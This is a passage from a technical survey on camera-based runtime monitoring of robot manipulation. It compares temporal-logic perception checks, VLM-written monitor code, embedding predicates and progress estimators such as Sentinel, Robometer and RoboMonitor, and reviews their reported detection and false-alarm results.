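and under an "always" rule one is enough for a false alarm. Real errors tend to come in runs. That lowers the figure, but it also makes the errors harder to remove by waiting a few frames before accepting a change.

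### Detecting and tracking objects

The most direct approach uses an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it with a class and a confidence, such as "cyclist, 0.75". A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and gives each object a number. Two objects count as "near" each other if the distance between their boxes is below a set limit.

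Signal temporal logic does not suit this kind of output because it works on a fixed list of signals, and the number of objects in view keeps changing. Timed quality temporal logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds statements about "every object in this frame" or "some object in this frame". It also adds a way to store a moment in time, so that a formula can compare an object's current state with its state at that moment. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends it to spatio-temporal perception logic, which can also express how regions overlap and how large they are, in two or three dimensions.

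One of their rules says that an object keeps its class for as long as it is visible. In slightly simplified form:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall i\,@x.\ \mathbf{G}\,\forall j\,\big(j = i \rightarrow C(j) = C(i)\big)$$

The first half of the rule picks any object $i$ in any frame and stores that moment as $x$. If an object $j$ in a later frame has the same number, the second half requires its class $C(j)$ to equal the stored class $C(i)$. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried the rule on six frames from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. The detector classified a person on a bicycle as a cyclist in the first two frames, with confidence falling from 0.75 to 0.57, and as a pedestrian in the third, so the rule became false 0.08 seconds after the first frame. Class changes also occurred in the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle's sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software kept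 changing her class and could not predict her path.

This rule constrains the detector's output, not the robot's behavior, so a monitor can check whether its detections are consistent without knowing what is actually in the scene. Another rule allows a confidently detected object to vanish in the middle of the image only if something else has moved in front of it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this second rule to the reference annotations of 21 KITTI sequences and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of them.

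They checked recordings after the fact. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) runs similar rules live in a driving simulator, on the output of the detector YOLO and a tracker. The test scenes include a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. The rules require that any object detected confidently away from the image's edges was also detected in the previous frame, and that each bounding box overlaps the object's previous one by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, each check took less than a millisecond per frame. Balakrishnan and colleagues report only computing times, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the detector's mistakes the rules caught.

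Rules that relate several objects become slow to check in a crowded scene, because the program tries every combination of objects. With three object variables, five objects give 125 combinations, and 40 objects, which a cluttered kitchen counter could easily hold, give 64,000. In Hekmatnejad and colleagues' test of such a rule, checking 25 frames took 0.06 seconds with five objects per frame and 20 seconds with 40.

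The more serious weakness is that most of the formulas assume the detector always detects the objects, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge. If it misses a drinking glass, the monitor evaluates the rule "the elbow stays 10 cm away from every glass" as true because its list contains no glass. The consistency rules can reveal a glass that flickers in and out of the detections, but not one that is never detected. Boxes also carry little information about an object's condition. For example, a jar has almost the same box whether its lid is screwed on or resting loosely on top.

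### Letting a VLM write the check

A VLM can describe conditions that no detector has a class for, but asking it about every frame is slow. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) therefore uses a VLM once per stage of the task to write a small program, which the robot then runs without the VLM.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a robot has to carry a pan of bread to the stove without losing the bread. GPT-4o receives the instruction and images from two cameras, then names the next subgoal and its conditions. Some conditions must hold throughout (the pan stays level, the bread stays in it) and others at the end (the pan is above the stove). A second model, which Zhou and colleagues trained on 219,356 robot images, marks the parts of the image that each condition concerns. Depth readings place these parts in three dimensions, and a fixed procedure reduces each part to a few points,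 joining them into a line or a surface where necessary. GPT-4o then receives the images again, with the points drawn in and numbered, and writes code that takes the points' positions and returns a verdict with a reason. A point tracker updates the positions as the robot moves.

The code itself can be simple geometry. Three points $p_1, p_2, p_3$ on the pan define the direction perpendicular to it,

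$$n = \frac{(p_2 - p_1) \times (p_3 - p_1)}{\lVert (p_2 - p_1) \times (p_3 - p_1) \rVert},$$

and the pan counts as level while the angle between $n$ and the vertical is at most 15°. For the bread, the code checks that the distance between a point on the bread and a point on the pan stays about the same. The program also receives the points' past positions, so it can check that something has moved by 2 cm or turned by 180°, which a single image can't show.

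Zhou and colleagues deliberately disturbed the robot and compared their system's success rates with those of DoReMi, an earlier system that repeatedly queries a VLM during the task. In both systems, the robot replans after an alarm.

| Task | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks; the gripper may drop one (30% chance per step) | 22% | 77% | 88% |
| Stack blocks; placement is off by up to 3 cm | 15% | 40% | 63% |
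| Sweep half of the blocks into an area | 0% | 17% | 75% |
| Pour tea, without a disturbance | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Real arm: someone moves the object during the grasp | 0% | 67–87% | 93–97% |
| Real arm: someone takes the object out of the hand | 0% | 60–77% | 90–97% |

The first four rows are simulations, and the ranges cover four kinds of object, from soft to transparent, with 30 trials each. The real arm's policy plans a grasp once and uses no later images, which explains the zeros. The tea task has only ten runs per figure, but in those runs DoReMi's monitor made the robot perform worse than it did with no monitor, because its VLM could not judge the teapot's tilt from a single image and gave wrong answers.

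Zhou and colleagues did not measure detection or false alarm rates. They argue that the code runs continuously and that no standard exists for scoring warnings of failures that haven't happened yet. The success rates don't show how often the code is wrong, because they also depend on how well the robot replans and don't reflect false alarms that only delay the task by a few seconds. The comparison with DoReMi is still informative, since both systems control the same policy.

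The method also depends heavily on having more than one camera view. In a book-shelving task, using only the front camera reduced the average success rate from 65% to 40%. Objects hid one another, and in the flat view GPT-4o mistook surfaces for lines and lines for points.

Before the robot moves, the system runs every branch of the new program on the current scene and requests new code if there is an error. This should catch code that crashes, but code that measures the wrong angle may run without an error. Some failures also don't visibly move the tracked points. Zhou and colleagues' examples are a gripper that pulls a drawer in the wrong direction and a faucet that is still running because the robot only partly closed it.

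The limits also have to be chosen. In Code-as-Monitor, a person sets tolerances such as the pan's 15° in advance, or the VLM suggests them. *Video2STL* (2026) describes a more systematic method, in which a VLM names the predicates and their order but the numbers come from the robot's own successful runs. If the gripper was within 4 cm of the jar at the moment of grasping in, say, 95% of those runs, 4 cm can serve as the limit for "near". The system sets deadlines the same way, from the delays between events. Using a percentile that tolerates a few outliers matters most under "always", because the single worst step decides the score. But these limits describe what is normal for the robot, so a robot that normally passes too close to people would get a limit that permits it.

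### Comparing the scene with a reference image

Some conditions are easier to show than to define. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a predicate by one or more reference images, such as photographs of a gripper that isn't holding anything. An encoder, a network trained beforehand on many images, turns each reference image into an embedding $z_g$ and the current camera image into an embedding $z_t$. The predicate holds if the current image is close enough to at least one of the references:

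$$\min_{g}\, d(z_t, z_g) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between embeddings and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. The approach relies on the encoder placing scenes with similar meaning close together. The temporal operators work as before, and the predicate's robustness score is $\varepsilon$ minus the distance.

In the paper's example, the reference images show an object the robot hasn't grasped, and the rule is that the robot should never grasp it. The threshold is 0.409.

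| Step | Distance to the nearest reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The rule's score falls to −0.018 at step 15, when the gripper grasps the object, and the monitor raises an alarm. The steady fall beforehand would have given some warning. But a margin of 0.006 between embeddings has no physical meaning, unlike a margin of 2 cm, so we can only judge whether it is large or small by comparing it with other rollouts.

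The threshold therefore has to come from data in which someone has marked, frame by frame, when the predicate is true. One option is to choose the value that gives the best F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of true cases that the monitor finds. The other option is conformal calibration. For each labeled rollout, take the frame that is furthest from the references among those in which the predicate is true. Sort these distances and pick one by the same rank formula as for an alarm threshold. With an allowed error of 10%, there is then at least a 90% chance that the monitor will recognize the predicate in every frame of a new, similar rollout in which it is true.

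Whether this guarantee makes the monitor safer depends on how the rule uses the predicate. If the rule is "the gripper is never near the hand", a monitor that recognizes every case of "near" catches every violation. If the rule is "the jar is always upright", the guarantee only limits false alarms, and a loose threshold may accept a tilted jar as upright. To guard against missed violations, an engineer can collect reference images of tilted jars and write the rule as "the jar is never tilted".

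In a simple simulation of a car steering toward a goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the F1-optimal threshold gave an average F1 of 0.817. Two existing methods, which measure how unusual an embedding is compared with successful rollouts, reached 0.790 and 0.751. The lead over the better of these is small, and it disappears with the conformal threshold, which averaged 0.789. Results varied widely between tasks, from 0.96 for picking and placing an object to 0.59 for sorting blocks.

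There is little evidence from real robots. Kapoor and colleagues compared their monitor with a VLM on five recordings from DROID, a large collection of manipulation data. The average F1 was 0.813 for their monitor and 0.390 for the VLM. The monitor got the order of the phases right in four recordings, and the VLM did so in two. The VLM was Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2024 model with only two billion parameters, yet it had the higher F1 on the one recording with four phases. The monitor's encoder had also been trained on DROID. A current VLM would probably do better but be slow. In tests for *WAtcher* (2026), a system that predicts hazards before a robot acts, GPT-6-Astra detected 43 of 57 hazards and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe cases. The VLMs tested took a median of 21–48 seconds per request.

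A second DROID test used 25 recordings in which the robot grasps an object and then releases it, 10 for calibration and 15 for evaluation. For "holding", precision was 0.72 and recall 0.75. For "released", recall was perfect but precision was 0.16, and the verdict was correct in only 16% of frames. These results imply that the monitor marked almost every frame as "released". According to Kapoor and colleagues, this happened because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. They add that the monitor still got the order of events right in every recording. This is weak evidence, because every recording contained a grasp followed by a release, and a predicate that is almost always true will also be true after the grasp.

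The labels for this test came from a sensor that measured how far the gripper was open. A robot also has that reading during a task, so a monitor for "holding" could combine it with the camera image.

### Predicting the safety margin directly

The methods so far first determine the facts and then apply the rule. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, instead train a network to estimate robustness scores from the last few images. The monitor subtracts a safety allowance from each estimate and certifies the rule as satisfied if the result is still positive. Otherwise it reports the result as uncertain. The rules look back over a fixed window, as in "the path ahead has been clear for the last five steps", so the monitor doesn't need to predict the future.

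Calibrating a network for one rule is routine. It would be tedious, though, to collect data and calibrate again whenever an operator changes the rule, and the main result of the paper is that this isn't necessary. The reason is that robustness scores combine only through minimums and maximums. Suppose three true margins are 6, 3 and 5 cm, and the network estimates 8, 5 and 6 cm, so that no estimate is more than 2 cm too high. The smallest estimate is 5 cm and the smallest true margin is 3 cm, which is again a difference of 2 cm. In general, if $\hat m_i - q \le m_i$ for every estimate $\hat m_i$ and true margin $m_i$, then

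$$\min_i \hat m_i - q \;\le\; \min_i m_i, \qquad \max_i \hat m_i - q \;\le\; \max_i m_i.$$

Addition can enlarge the worst error. Here the three margins sum to 14 cm and the estimates to 19 cm, so the error has grown to 5 cm. Minimum and maximum never enlarge it, so a formula can nest them to any depth and the allowance $q$ still suffices. The only restriction is that negations must go into the basic predicates, because negating a combined score would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

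Calibration therefore only needs to cover the basic scores. For each calibration episode, the procedure scales the overestimates of all the scores to comparable size and records the largest. The usual rank formula then gives $q$. With 90% probability, all the lower bounds are valid together, and so is the lower bound for every rule built from them. The allowance doesn't grow with the number of rules. It can shrink for a particular rule if the program recalculates $q$ from the stored errors of only the scores that rule uses, but the guarantee then covers that rule alone. The published results use this tighter version.

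Hoxha and colleagues tested two designs. The rolling monitor estimates seven current margins at each step and stores past estimates. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the smallest and largest value of each margin over five windows of different lengths, for 70 numbers in total. They prove that no smaller set of information would be enough for this family of rules. Each of the 70 numbers is the score of a permitted rule, so any representation that can score every rule must determine all 70.

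In the first test, a simulated robot drove through a crossing among three pedestrians while the monitor received 64 × 64 pixel overhead images with added fog, noise or compression. The rule was that the robot has kept its distance from whatever is in front of it, and the table gives the share of moments that each monitor certified as safe under this rule. The rule was true throughout, so the ideal score is 100%. The baseline uses a standard correction that divides the allowed error among all the estimates a rule needs.

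| Length of the window | Baseline | Rolling | Semantic-basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 86.7% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 5 steps | 55.9% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 17 steps | 36.2% | 60.0% | 87.4% |

The rolling monitor's allowance has to cover the worst of many separate estimates, so it grows from 0.21 to 2.25 as the window gets longer. The semantic-basis monitor estimates the result for the whole window at once, and its allowance grows only from 0.33 to 0.56.

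The guarantee behind these figures covers one randomly chosen moment in an episode. When it had to cover every moment, both designs certified far fewer moments, only about 36% with the 17-step window.

The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. Hoxha and colleagues drew small bird's-eye views from the recorded positions instead of using camera frames, which removes most visual difficulties, such as glare or one car hiding another. For a lane-change rule that requires space in front and on both sides, the semantic-basis monitor certified 77% of moments and the rolling monitor 68%, with no false certificates. But the rule was true almost all the time, so there were few chances to issue a false certificate.

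Another rule was broken in about 4% of moments. The semantic-basis monitor certified 31.9% of these unsafe moments as safe, and the rolling monitor 10.4%. Neither result violates the guarantee, which allows the lower bound to be wrong in 10% of all moments. If only 4% of moments are unsafe, a monitor could certify all of them as safe and still meet the guarantee. The stricter guarantee for whole episodes produced no false certificates, but the share of certified moments fell from 85% to 52% for one monitor and from 72% to 46% for the other. The 90% guarantee is therefore a poor guide to how many rare dangers a monitor will miss, and an engineer has to measure that separately.

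### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What people must label | What an alarm can tell a person | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and perception logic | boxes and classes for training the detector | which object broke which rule, and in which frame | a correct evaluation of the rule, if the detections are correct |
| Code-as-Monitor | nothing for a new task, if the existing models recognize its objects | a written reason and the measured angle or distance | nothing |
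| Embedding Temporal Logic | reference images, and the true frames in calibration rollouts | the nearest reference image and a distance without a unit | a chosen chance of recognizing every true case in a similar rollout |
| Predicted margins | the true value of every margin in the training and calibration data | which margin is uncertain, but not why | a chosen chance that the certified margins are valid, for a whole family of rules |

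The methods with statistical guarantees need the most specific labels and give the least helpful explanations. An operator who reads "the pan is tilted by 22°" can check this by looking at the pan. Given an embedding distance of 0.427, the operator can at best compare two pictures, which Kapoor and colleagues list as a limitation. The guarantees also depend on new rollouts resembling the calibration data, whereas a geometric check means the same thing in an unfamiliar kitchen as long as the tracked points stay on the right objects.

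A sensible design for the jar rule would probably combine the methods. Tracked points can show whether the jar is upright and on the table, and the gripper's sensors help show whether it is held. Checking whether the jar is closed is harder, because a lid that needs another quarter turn has nearly the same shape and appearance as a tight one. Neither a geometric check nor a reference image is likely to distinguish them, so the robot may have to test the lid by turning it.

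It is still unclear how well any such design would work on a real arm. Zhou and colleagues measured completed tasks, Kapoor and colleagues measured phases in recordings, and the other experiments used traffic or a simulated crossing. None of these studies counted how many broken safety rules a camera-based monitor catches while a real arm is working.

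## How can a robot tell that a task is not getting done?

A robot can obey every safety rule and still make no progress, for example by repeatedly turning a jar lid that is on crooked. A time limit detects this only when it expires. To raise an alarm earlier, say after twenty seconds, a monitor has to estimate how much of the task the robot has done and whether it is still making progress.

A single image is rarely enough to show that a task is not getting done. A gripper resting on a lid looks the same whether the rollout is going well or the robot has frozen, and only earlier images show that nothing has moved for ten seconds. If the robot shelves the wrong jar without hesitating, a monitor can detect the mistake only if it also has the instruction.

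### Comparing one prediction with the next

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, an influential early design for monitoring learned policies. It has a fast detector, which compares the policy's successive predictions, and a slow one, which asks a VLM about the video. The box-closing tests described earlier, from Agia's dissertation, evaluated these detectors.

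The fast detector relies on the overlap between action chunks. In the box task, the policy predicts 16 movements, executes four and then predicts 16 more. The last 12 movements of the old chunk and the first 12 of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. If the policy's plan switches from one chunk to the next between passing a lid on the left and passing it on the right, it will probably hit the lid.

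It isn't enough to compare one old chunk with one new chunk, because the policies in question choose their chunks partly at random. Where left and right are equally good, two predictions can differ although nothing has gone wrong. The detector therefore samples a batch of chunks at each prediction (32 in the box task, 256 in some others) and measures how far apart the two batches are. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

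$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are random chunks from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ are random chunks from the new one, and $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical chunks and approaches 0 for very different ones. Suppose every chunk goes clearly left or clearly right:

- If both batches are split evenly, $D = 0.5 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$.
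- If the old batch is split and the new one goes entirely left, $D = 0.5 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The policy has made up its mind, which is normal.
- If the old batch goes entirely left and the new one entirely right, $D = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2$.

The detector adds up $D$ over the rollout and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold set by conformal calibration. It was the only method tested with a balanced accuracy above 90% on pushing a T-shaped block into place, a task with several good routes. A simpler version, which measured the distance from the old chunk to the most similar new one, did much worse.

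Adding up the disagreement lets the detector catch a constant slight jitter that would look harmless at any single step. But the sum can only grow, so a slow rollout that is going well might pass the threshold just by taking longer.

The detector also misses failures when a policy's successive predictions agree with each other. In another simulated task, two robots had to cover an object with a cloth. When the object lay outside the range of positions in the training data, the policy usually let go of the cloth before reaching the object and succeeded in only 3% of rollouts. Its successive predictions still agreed, and the detector caught only 12% of the failures in the cloth task.

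### Asking a VLM whether the robot will finish

Sentinel's slow detector sends a VLM the video so far, at about one frame per second, with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It includes the two times because a slow robot halfway through a task can look much like a stuck one. The prompt instructs the VLM to write questions about the movements of the robot and the objects, answer them, compare the progress with the time left, and conclude with "ok" or "failure". The VLM is to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time.

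When GPT-4o received only the latest image instead of the video, it raised a false alarm in every successful box rollout, because it couldn't tell whether the lids were closed without seeing them move. With the video, its false alarm rate was 9%.

The choice of VLM mattered just as much. GPT-4o was the best of three models on the box task, but it raised false alarms in 95% of the successful cloth rollouts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false alarm rate was 16% on the cloth task but 65% on the box task. Agia and colleagues used the better model for each task. For the cloth, they also took a majority vote over three prompts. One prompt included a video of a successful rollout, and another included images of the finished task. Picking the model separately for each task makes the combined results somewhat optimistic, since someone with a new task would not know in advance which model would work better.

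| Task | Fast detector | VLM | Both (Sentinel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box (simulated) | 99% detected, 6% false alarms | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Cover an object with a cloth (simulated) | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Push a chair under a table (real robot) | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does, so it catches more failures but also gives the false alarms of both. The real-robot results come from only ten successes and ten failures, and the fast detector's threshold was set from another ten successes. With so few, the lowest limit the threshold can guarantee on the false alarm rate is about 9%. The VLM's verdicts have no guarantee.

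Agia and colleagues split the work mainly because the VLM was slow. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to respond. A robot that moves erratically can knock something over in that time, but a stuck robot can usually wait. So they left erratic behavior to the fast detector, which needs almost no compute, and queried the VLM only twice per rollout. Fewer queries also cost less and leave fewer chances for a false alarm.

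A 14-second wait for the VLM can be too long even for a stuck robot. Agia and colleagues tested the detectors on recorded rollouts, so the published detection times are positions in the recording and don't include that wait. In the cloth task, which had a 13-second limit, the VLM typically detected a failure from the first 12 seconds of video, so with a 14-second response the alarm would have come after the rollout ended. The slow responses in the *WAtcher* tests show that the delay has not disappeared since 2024.

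### Progress as a number

A smaller model trained for the purpose can give an estimate at every frame, for example a number from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (finished). The difficulty is finding labels to train it on. The cheapest ones come from the clock. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

These labels assume that progress rises steadily with time. Dividing by each demonstration's length corrects for differences in overall speed, but not for differences in how people split their time among the steps. Suppose one person spends the first 10 of 20 seconds aligning the lid, and another spends the first 30 of 40. The moment the lid starts to turn is then labeled 0.5 in the first recording and 0.75 in the second.

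For failed rollouts, the labels make no sense at all. A robot that has turned a crooked lid for a minute is not 100% done, and having people estimate its progress frame by frame would be expensive. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use clock labels for successful recordings and train on comparisons to make use of the rest. Robometer is a reward model, a network that scores how well a robot is doing, usually so that a policy can learn from the scores. During training it receives two videos and an instruction, and has to predict which video fulfills the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

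- A successful and a failed attempt at the same task.
- Videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. The other gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- A normal clip and a version in which part of the clip runs backward. The progress labels fall during the backward part, which gives the model examples of a robot undoing its own work.

None of this requires anyone to label individual frames of a failure. The training data contain over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robots. All clips have eight frames, so the model can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality. Once trained, Robometer needs only one video, and for each frame it outputs a progress estimate and a probability that the task is complete.

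Liang and colleagues also trained versions without some of these ingredients and tested them on videos from six settings that were not in the training data:

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts (−1 to 1) | Final progress: successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed rollouts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
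| Plus comparisons with failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time is almost the same in every row. A model trained only on progress labels can follow a successful rollout well, but it gives failures nearly the same final score as successes, so it is a poor monitor. Training on backward clips, which show steps being undone, was especially important. Without them, the full model's gap in final score between successes and failures shrank from 0.32 to 0.15.

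To detect failures, Liang and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in the progress curve, such as an estimate that levels off or swings up and down without reaching success. They tested this on 100 rollouts of a real arm in seven tasks, without training or calibration for those tasks. Half of the 70 failures were drops, spills and other irreversible accidents, and the other half were rollouts that stalled or ended too early. Robometer's average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, a similar model that grades progress from 1 to 5, and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. Robometer's scores ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana.

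These F1 scores are hard to interpret. With 70 failures in 100 rollouts, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have an ordinary F1 of 0.82 for detecting failures. But VLAC, a model that flagged most rollouts as failures, scored zero on five of the seven tasks, so the published score apparently also depends on recognizing successes. The scores can be used to compare the models in this test, but they can't be compared with F1 scores from other papers.

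Robometer's completion estimate did well in a separate experiment, in which a real arm learned by trial and error to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. The reward model determined when an attempt counted as a success. Robometer signaled success when its probability exceeded 0.6, and all 18 of its success signals were correct. RoboReward's were correct 6 times and wrong 45 times, often because the robot had moved some other object. The two models were tested on different attempts, in separate learning runs, but the difference is large. Such an error would be serious in a monitor, because the robot would stop before finishing the task and raise no alarm.

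### Letting the estimate fall

A clip played backward only crudely imitates a mistake, since a real bottle drops out of the gripper and rolls away. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected examples of real mistakes instead in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 recordings of one type of robot either turning and pushing parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. The annotations mark where each stage of the task begins and ends, and which frames show an error, such as the robot closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object.

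Every stage has a fixed share of the total progress, so a slow grasp doesn't change the label at which the next stage begins. Within a stage, the label rises steadily until an error starts. It then falls by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame, where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it was rising, $v$ is its value when the error starts, and $L$ is the number of frames the error lasts. Suppose a stage takes 100 frames and covers progress from 0.2 to 0.6, so that $\alpha = 0.004$. If an error begins at frame 50, when the label is 0.4, and lasts 20 frames, the label falls to 0.32. It then has to rise by 0.28 in the remaining 30 frames, or about 0.009 per frame.

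The drop in labeled progress depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work it undoes. A bottle that slips slightly gets the same decrease as one that falls back into the bin if both errors last equally long. The labels therefore show when progress drops more realistically than how much it drops.

Wang and colleagues trained a model called REMORA on these labels. At every frame, it outputs a probability for each of 201 progress values between 0 and 1. The distribution helps when an image fits two stages of a task. If progress is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average of 0.5 is certainly wrong. REMORA instead picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, and it carries a small visual memory from frame to frame. The estimate can still fall if the distribution has a peak at a lower value, but an early wrong choice may persist as long as the wrong peak does.

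On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained errors, REMORA's estimates were off by 3.3 percentage points on average. Taking the median of the same distributions instead gave an error of 6.0 points. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same labels, was off by 3.5 points and ranked the frames by progress slightly better than REMORA, though its estimates were much less smooth. But the marked errors make up only about 3% of the bottle data, so these averages are weak evidence of how well either model follows a mistake as it happens.

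Wang and colleagues also point out a flaw in a common test of progress models, which measures the correlation between estimated progress and time. Suppose a robot's true progress at five successive moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, because it drops the jar after the third moment and then picks it up again. A model that estimates all five values perfectly would score only 0.5 on this test, while one that ignores the images and counts frames would score 1. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how well the estimates agree with the labels instead.

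REMORA has no alarm rule, and ReSTEP shows why one would be hard to choose. Every recording in the dataset ends in success, including the 263 with mistakes. If failure means that the task is incomplete at the end, an alarm at any of those mistakes would be a false alarm, because the robot or a human operator corrected them. Waiting to see whether the robot recovers would avoid these false alarms but delay the detection of real failures.

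### Recognizing the phase

A number like 0.43 does little to help a program decide what the robot should do next. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that instead identifies the current phase, such as "pick", "handover" or "place". At each step, it also outputs the probabilities that something has failed and that the task is complete. It uses only the instruction and the last eight time steps of video from two or three cameras, so it can monitor any policy without access to the policy's internals.

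People have to label the phase, failures and completion throughout each training recording, which is slow. To reduce the labeling needed, Ajith and colleagues first trained the model on 25 hours of unlabeled robot recordings. It learned to predict what the cameras would show after given commands, to infer the commands from the change between two views, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. With 52 labeled rollouts, 13 for each of four tasks, it recognized the phase correctly in 93.1% of cases. Robometer reached 88.8% after further training on the same labels and 91.7% with 100 labeled rollouts.

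Phase accuracy is a weak guide to how well a monitor detects failures. A robot that repeatedly reaches for an object and misses is in the phase "pick" the whole time, so a monitor that outputs "pick" is right at every step. Ajith and colleagues measured failure detection separately, by average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all possible thresholds. With 52 labeled rollouts, RoboMonitor reached 45.9%, well below Robometer's 59.4%. With 100, RoboMonitor reached 72.0% and Robometer 67.7%. Robometer likely did better with 52 rollouts partly because it had already learned from many failed rollouts.

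The estimated phase also has to be stable, because a program that acts on it might restart a step whenever the estimate changes by mistake. In a version of the monitor without the extra pretraining, training on only the last step of each video window produced an estimate that changed for no reason in 15.2% of cases. Training on every step and penalizing both sudden changes and disagreement between overlapping windows reduced this to 5.0%. At 5% per step, a false change would still occur about once every 20 steps.

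Ajith and colleagues then connected RoboMonitor to a program that selects the robot's skills and starts a prepared recovery when the monitor reports a failure. In 40 trials, two real arms picked up reels, passed them from one to the other and packed them. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The monitor took about 0.2 seconds per verdict and never triggered a recovery without cause. This is a good result, but with only 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials. Both stages of the monitor's training had also included reel packing, so the trials did not test it on a new task.

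RoboMonitor assigns one phase to the whole robot at a time. This works when the arms cooperate, as in a handover, but not when one stirs a pot while the other fetches a plate.

### Learning the order of steps from normal runs

Labeled failures are scarce, so it would be convenient to learn the phases from successful recordings alone. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean, 2026) does this without frame-by-frame human labels. The inputs are recordings of normal runs, a short task description such as "pick the cup", and a list of 16 predicates, including "in front of", "on" and "holding". A VLM describes each frame in which the arm moves. A language model summarizes each run from these descriptions, merges the summaries into one description of the skill, and turns that into a graph. Each node is a stage with the predicates that should hold in it,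 and the arrows are the permitted transitions.

During a task, a VLM receives the latest images and the graph, and outputs either the current stage or "uncertain". The monitor raises an alarm when the output changes and no arrow in the graph matches the change. No arrow leads to "uncertain", so the monitor also raises an alarm when the object goes out of view.

Mitrevski and colleagues illustrate the method with three failed runs. In one, the robot grasped a cup and dropped it. After a short delay, the VLM correctly classified the robot as only being in front of the cup again. But the monitor would also have raised frequent alarms before the drop, because the graph had no arrow from "in front of cup" back to "approaching cup" and the VLM's output was often uncertain while the gripper hid part of the cup. In another run, the robot was still holding a cup it had to put down, but the VLM labeled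 the cup as already placed, probably because another one was standing on the counter.

A person can read the graph and add a missing arrow, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only a score. Mitrevski and colleagues also reused the cup graph for a different robot picking up an apple by replacing the word "cup". But they did not measure detection or false alarm rates, or test whether the VLM is fast enough for live use. Their numerical results compare the generated summaries with handwritten ones. The similarity was generally above 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical, but a language model that had seen no recordings scored between 0.76 and 0.92.

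The alarm rule can also miss a lack of progress. A robot that freezes in front of the cup stays in one stage, so it makes no forbidden transition. If someone adds an arrow to let the robot retry a grasp, the graph allows unlimited retries. To detect either problem, the monitor would have to count attempts or measure the time spent in each stage.

### Slow or stuck?

An alarm for lack of progress needs a limit on how slow the robot can be. One option is to estimate the finishing time from the robot's average rate so far. If progress has reached 0.4 after 30 seconds, where 1 means the task is complete, the robot will finish after 75 seconds at the same rate, so a monitor with a one-minute limit would raise an alarm. This assumes that a robot that was slow at one step will be slow at the next. If it spent most of the 30 seconds aligning a difficult lid and the lid is now on, it may still finish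 within the minute.

A monitor can also raise an alarm when the progress estimate has not risen for a while, but the estimate can level off for reasons unrelated to the robot. When Liang and colleagues gave Robometer a brief instruction for making coffee, its estimate stalled and sometimes fell while the robot was working properly. With an instruction that listed the steps, the estimate rose throughout.

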